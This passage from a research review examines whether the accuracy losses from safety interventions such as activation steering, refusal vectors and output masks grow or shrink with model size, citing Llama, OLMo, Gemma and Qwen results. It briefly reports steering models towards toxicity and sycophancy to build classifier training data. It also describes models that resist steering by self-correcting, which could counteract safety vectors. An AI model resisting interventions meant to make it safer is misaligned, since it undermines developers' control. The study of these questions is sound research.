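| While rating only | Whether the intervention changes how sure the model claims to be |
| Throughout | The combined effect that a user would experience |

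The researchers would record the model's stated confidence and the probability of each answer, calculating the probability from both the original and the altered logits where the method provides them. As with accuracy, they would count refusals separately and compare versions only on the questions that the model answered and rated in all of them.

The test would need thousands of questions, because chance alone produces some calibration error. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 7 points. With 5,000 answers, it would be about 1.4.

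Some interventions switch on only when needed. Tests of how they affect calibration should include many questions from subjects likely to trigger them, such as medicine and computer security. An average over ordinary trivia could hide the effect, as it can for accuracy.

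## Do the costs grow or shrink with model size?

The evidence shows no consistent trend. In the most direct comparison, steering reduced accuracy less in a 70-billion-parameter model than in an 8-billion-parameter one, but it also changed the larger model's behaviour less. In other tests, the loss grew with size or was largest in a mid-sized model.

The costs could plausibly shrink or grow with model size. A larger model may be more confident in its right answers, so an intervention would have to shift its probabilities further to cause a mistake. It may also be better at correcting mistakes. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, larger reasoning models recovered more reliably from disruptions to their reasoning. But the same robustness could protect the behaviour a developer wants to change, who would then have to intervene more strongly.

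Suppose a steering strength of 1 raises a small model's refusal rate by 20 points and lowers its accuracy by 4. In a large model, the same strength raises the refusal rate by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 2. To get the same 20-point rise in the large model, the developer might have to double the strength. The large model would then lose 4 points of accuracy, the same as the small one, if the loss is proportional to strength, and 8 points if the loss grows with the square of the strength.

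### Steering Llama 8B and Llama 70B

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and sets a value for each feature.

The researchers tried 14 goals, mostly about style, such as making the model funny, concise or motivational. They class four of them (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading) as relevant to safety, but none of the 14 was refusal.

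For each goal, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, which exposed them to more steering than a one-letter answer would have. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the target behaviour.

| Condition | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
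|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Written instruction | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Auto Steer and instruction | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the smaller model and 12.1 in the larger one. These losses include answers that gave no final choice in the required form, most of which were incoherent.

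Accuracy losses differed widely between goals, which the averages don't show. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model towards concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points, but steering it towards an educational style lowered it to 24.7%. The larger model also had severe failures, such as a fall to 36.3% accuracy when the goal was to be motivational.

The larger model also looks worse if one counts mistakes instead of correct answers. Its error rate rose by 83%, from 14.5% to 26.6%, while the smaller model's rose by 50%, from 35.9% to 53.7%.

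### Adjusting for the size of the effect

Auto Steer raised the average behaviour score by 0.56 in the smaller model and by 0.48 in the larger one, so the two accuracy losses come from effects of different sizes. If we assume, as a rough adjustment, that the loss is proportional to the effect, the smaller model would lose 15.4 points at an effect of 0.48, and the gap between the models would shrink from 5.7 points to 3.3.

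That assumption may be too simple, since accuracy in other steering experiments fell faster at higher strengths. At the matched level, the smaller model would lose about 13.4 points if the loss grows with the square of the effect, or about 11.6 points, slightly less than the larger model, if the loss grows with the cube.

The order reverses when a written instruction accompanies the steering, and the smaller model loses less accuracy for each point gained in behaviour score. In the smaller model, the combination raised the behaviour score by 1.08 and lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, or about 10 points of accuracy per point of behaviour. In the larger model, the changes were 0.24 and 6.5 points, or about 27 per point of behaviour. Part of the smaller model's advantage probably comes from the instruction, which on its own had almost no effect on the larger model.

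The behaviour score is also a rough basis for matching. Most ratings were close to 1 or 5, and some goals left almost no room for improvement. For example, both models already scored 4.9 for a professional tone without steering. The same average rise could therefore come from different goals in each model.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength and acknowledge that this could explain the difference between the models. The default may be closer to the smaller model's breaking point. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, so they differ in training as well as size.

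Other results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that the method matters at least as much as model size. One form of honesty steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, while activation capping caused no overall loss on four benchmarks.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They built a refusal vector from contrasting pairs and had each model choose between refusing and complying with a harmful request. They tried the vector at each layer separately and compared the largest effects.

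The effect was smaller in larger models, and the researchers fitted this curve:

largest effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42 × billions of parameters)

The curve gives a change of about 21 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 13 billion and 8 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The curve is poor evidence of a general law because it has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so it could pass through almost any three results that fall and then level off.

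Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in a larger model drowns out the vector. They did not report the vector's length relative to the residual stream, so it may instead have been a smaller relative change in the larger models. At every size, steering away from refusal also had a larger effect than steering towards it, perhaps because safety training had left little room for more refusals. A developer who wants a safer model would usually need to steer towards refusal, the direction with the smaller effect.

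The study did not measure capability, so it does not show that larger models lose more. However, it shows that comparing models at equal intervention strength can understate how much a larger model loses, as in the example with 10 and 20 points of refusal. In a comparison at equal effect, the result depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the developer strengthens the intervention.

A second model family shows a similar pattern. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers unfaithful to a source text. They wanted bad examples for training safety classifiers. They combined steering success, coherence and variety of wording into one score and compared the models across 16 pairings of target and method. The smaller model scored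 significantly higher in eight pairings and the larger one in two.

Coherence is the only part of that score that resembles a measure of capability, and the researchers did not test whether the models could still solve problems. They found that stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's answers and lengthened the larger model's. These changes in length could affect reasoning.

The trend is reversed among much smaller models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average steering effect grew about 3.4-fold, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the largest of these models is about the size of the smallest Llama 2. Steering may become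 easier as models learn to represent more concepts and then harder again at larger sizes.

None of these three studies compares how much accuracy models of different sizes lose for the same intervention effect. Yang and colleagues come closer with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For A-PSR, the adaptive steering method that acts on every layer, the average side effect in both models was about 9% of the range for each point of concept expression. The published figures are rounded, so the true side effects per point could differ by up to about a tenth.

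The other steering methods in that study are less useful for comparing model sizes, because most of them acted at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger one. Yang and colleagues also suspect that the smaller model's low scores hid some of the damage from steering, since a model cannot get worse on questions it already gets wrong.

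### Noticing and correcting a disturbance

A larger model might lose less accuracy because it detects when steering has disrupted its output. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested this by asking five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. They set the steering strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. The models therefore started with similar levels of disruption, which most comparisons across model sizes do not ensure.

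In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still active. It restarted successfully like this in 3.8% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The 70B model's rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt included an instruction to stop if it noticed itself going off topic.

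Sprejer and colleagues compared the same two Llama models, so recovery could explain part of the gap between them, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if every successful restart turned a wrong answer into a right one, a rate of 3.8% would add less than 4 points. However, the count leaves out silent recoveries, in which the output returns to the subject without mentioning a mistake.

Size may not explain the difference, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma had no clear advantage over much smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but was no more likely to improve its answer.

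The researchers point out that recovery could also work against safety, because a model cannot distinguish a harmful disturbance from a helpful one and so might counteract a vector meant to make it safer. A developer could respond by steering more strongly, but that might bring back the loss of accuracy that recovery had prevented.

### Masks and other interventions

The best evidence on masks comes from the Qwen3.5 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested at four sizes. The models reasoned freely and then gave an answer in JSON. The mask enforced the JSON format and the correct number of letters in the answer:

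| Model | Last Letter, four names: no mask → mask | Last Letter, eight names: no mask → mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% → 75.5% | 18.1% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.3% → 88.8% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% → 92.8% | 65.7% → 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% → 95.7% | 79.5% → 83.9% |

The mask helped at every size, but it helped the smallest model most, partly because that model often failed to write valid JSON without it. On the four-name task, the gain shrank to 1.8 points in the largest model, which had few mistakes left to correct. On the harder task, the three larger models all gained about 4 or 5 points. A mask can therefore still help larger models if the task is hard enough for them.

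A rule that forbids the model's natural answer hurts performance, and the available tests do not show the loss shrinking in larger models. When Nguyen and colleagues banned the natural labels for film reviews, the smallest of the four models tested lost the least accuracy.

Other interventions have no common direction either:

| Intervention and test | Models, from smallest to largest | Accuracy lost, in points |
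|---|---|---|
| TypeScript rule always on, HumanEval | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 3.7, 7.9, 2.8 |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, GSM8K | Llama 2: 7B, 13B | 2.2, 5.8 |
| ZeroThink, MATH-500 | R1-distilled Qwen: 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 13.2, 13.6, 18.6, 12.6 |
| Auto Steer, MMLU with written reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8, 12.1 |

Chance could account for some of these differences, especially on a test as small as HumanEval. The researchers also did not adjust the interventions to have the same effect at each size. A mid-sized model may lose the most because it solves many of the problems but only barely, while a small model solves few to begin with and a large one solves them easily.

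### Size or newer training?

Models of about the same size can differ far more than Llama 8B and 70B did. In the AlphaSteer experiments, an always-on refusal vector lowered GSM8K scores by 16 to 95 points across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Raj used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to keep size from being the main source of variation, and the usable range of steering still varied by model. A difference between one small model and one large model could therefore be due to something other than size.

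In their study of the format tax, Lee and colleagues found that asking for structured output lowered performance in every open model they tested, while recent closed models were resistant. They could not determine how the closed models became resistant, or whether open models could catch up through training, size or both.

Newer training can also cause a performance loss, which may be why the XML grammar in the same study hurt GPT-5.4 nano much more than the older GPT-5 nano.

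Early research suggested that larger models would lose less performance from safety training. In 2022, Anthropic researchers reported that training with human feedback lowered small models' benchmark scores but not those of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested changes to model weights, and their models are now very old. Since then, larger models have not reliably avoided such losses, as the 32-billion-parameter model in *Safety Tax* shows.

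To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need several models from one family, trained on the same data with the same method. They would steer each at the same relative depth, choose strengths that change the target behaviour equally, and test them on problems that are similarly difficult for each model. OLMo 2 would be a reasonable starting point, since Deshpande and colleagues have already shown how to steer models of two sizes from that family.

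### What the results allow for frontier models

Frontier models may show no loss in performance because the test is too easy for them. *Capacity, Not Format* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, lost 5.3 points on AIME when it had to use structured formats. The comparison included an ordinary prose prompt with the same information, so longer or more detailed instructions should not explain the loss. On a single 30-problem exam, 5.3 points is fewer than two problems, so the exact figure matters less than the warning that easy tests can hide losses. The result also concerns output format, and a safety intervention might have a larger or smaller effect.

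There is less evidence about steering. Among open models, published capability tests appear to stop at about 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually cannot edit the activations of closed models, but the developers can. In 2024, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is not public, to reduce social bias. According to Sprejer and colleagues, the steering had unpredictable effects on other behaviour and made the text less coherent at extreme strengths. Claude 3 Sonnet is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

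Extrapolating from the Llama results to a much larger model gives predictions that depend heavily on the assumptions used. If the loss changes by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size, the unadjusted figures predict a loss of about 5 points for a model with a trillion parameters. The prediction rises to about 8 points if the loss is assumed to be proportional to the effect, and to nearly 13 if it is assumed to grow with the cube of the effect. All three predictions rest on the same two models and one default setting, so a developer would have to measure the loss on the frontier model itself.
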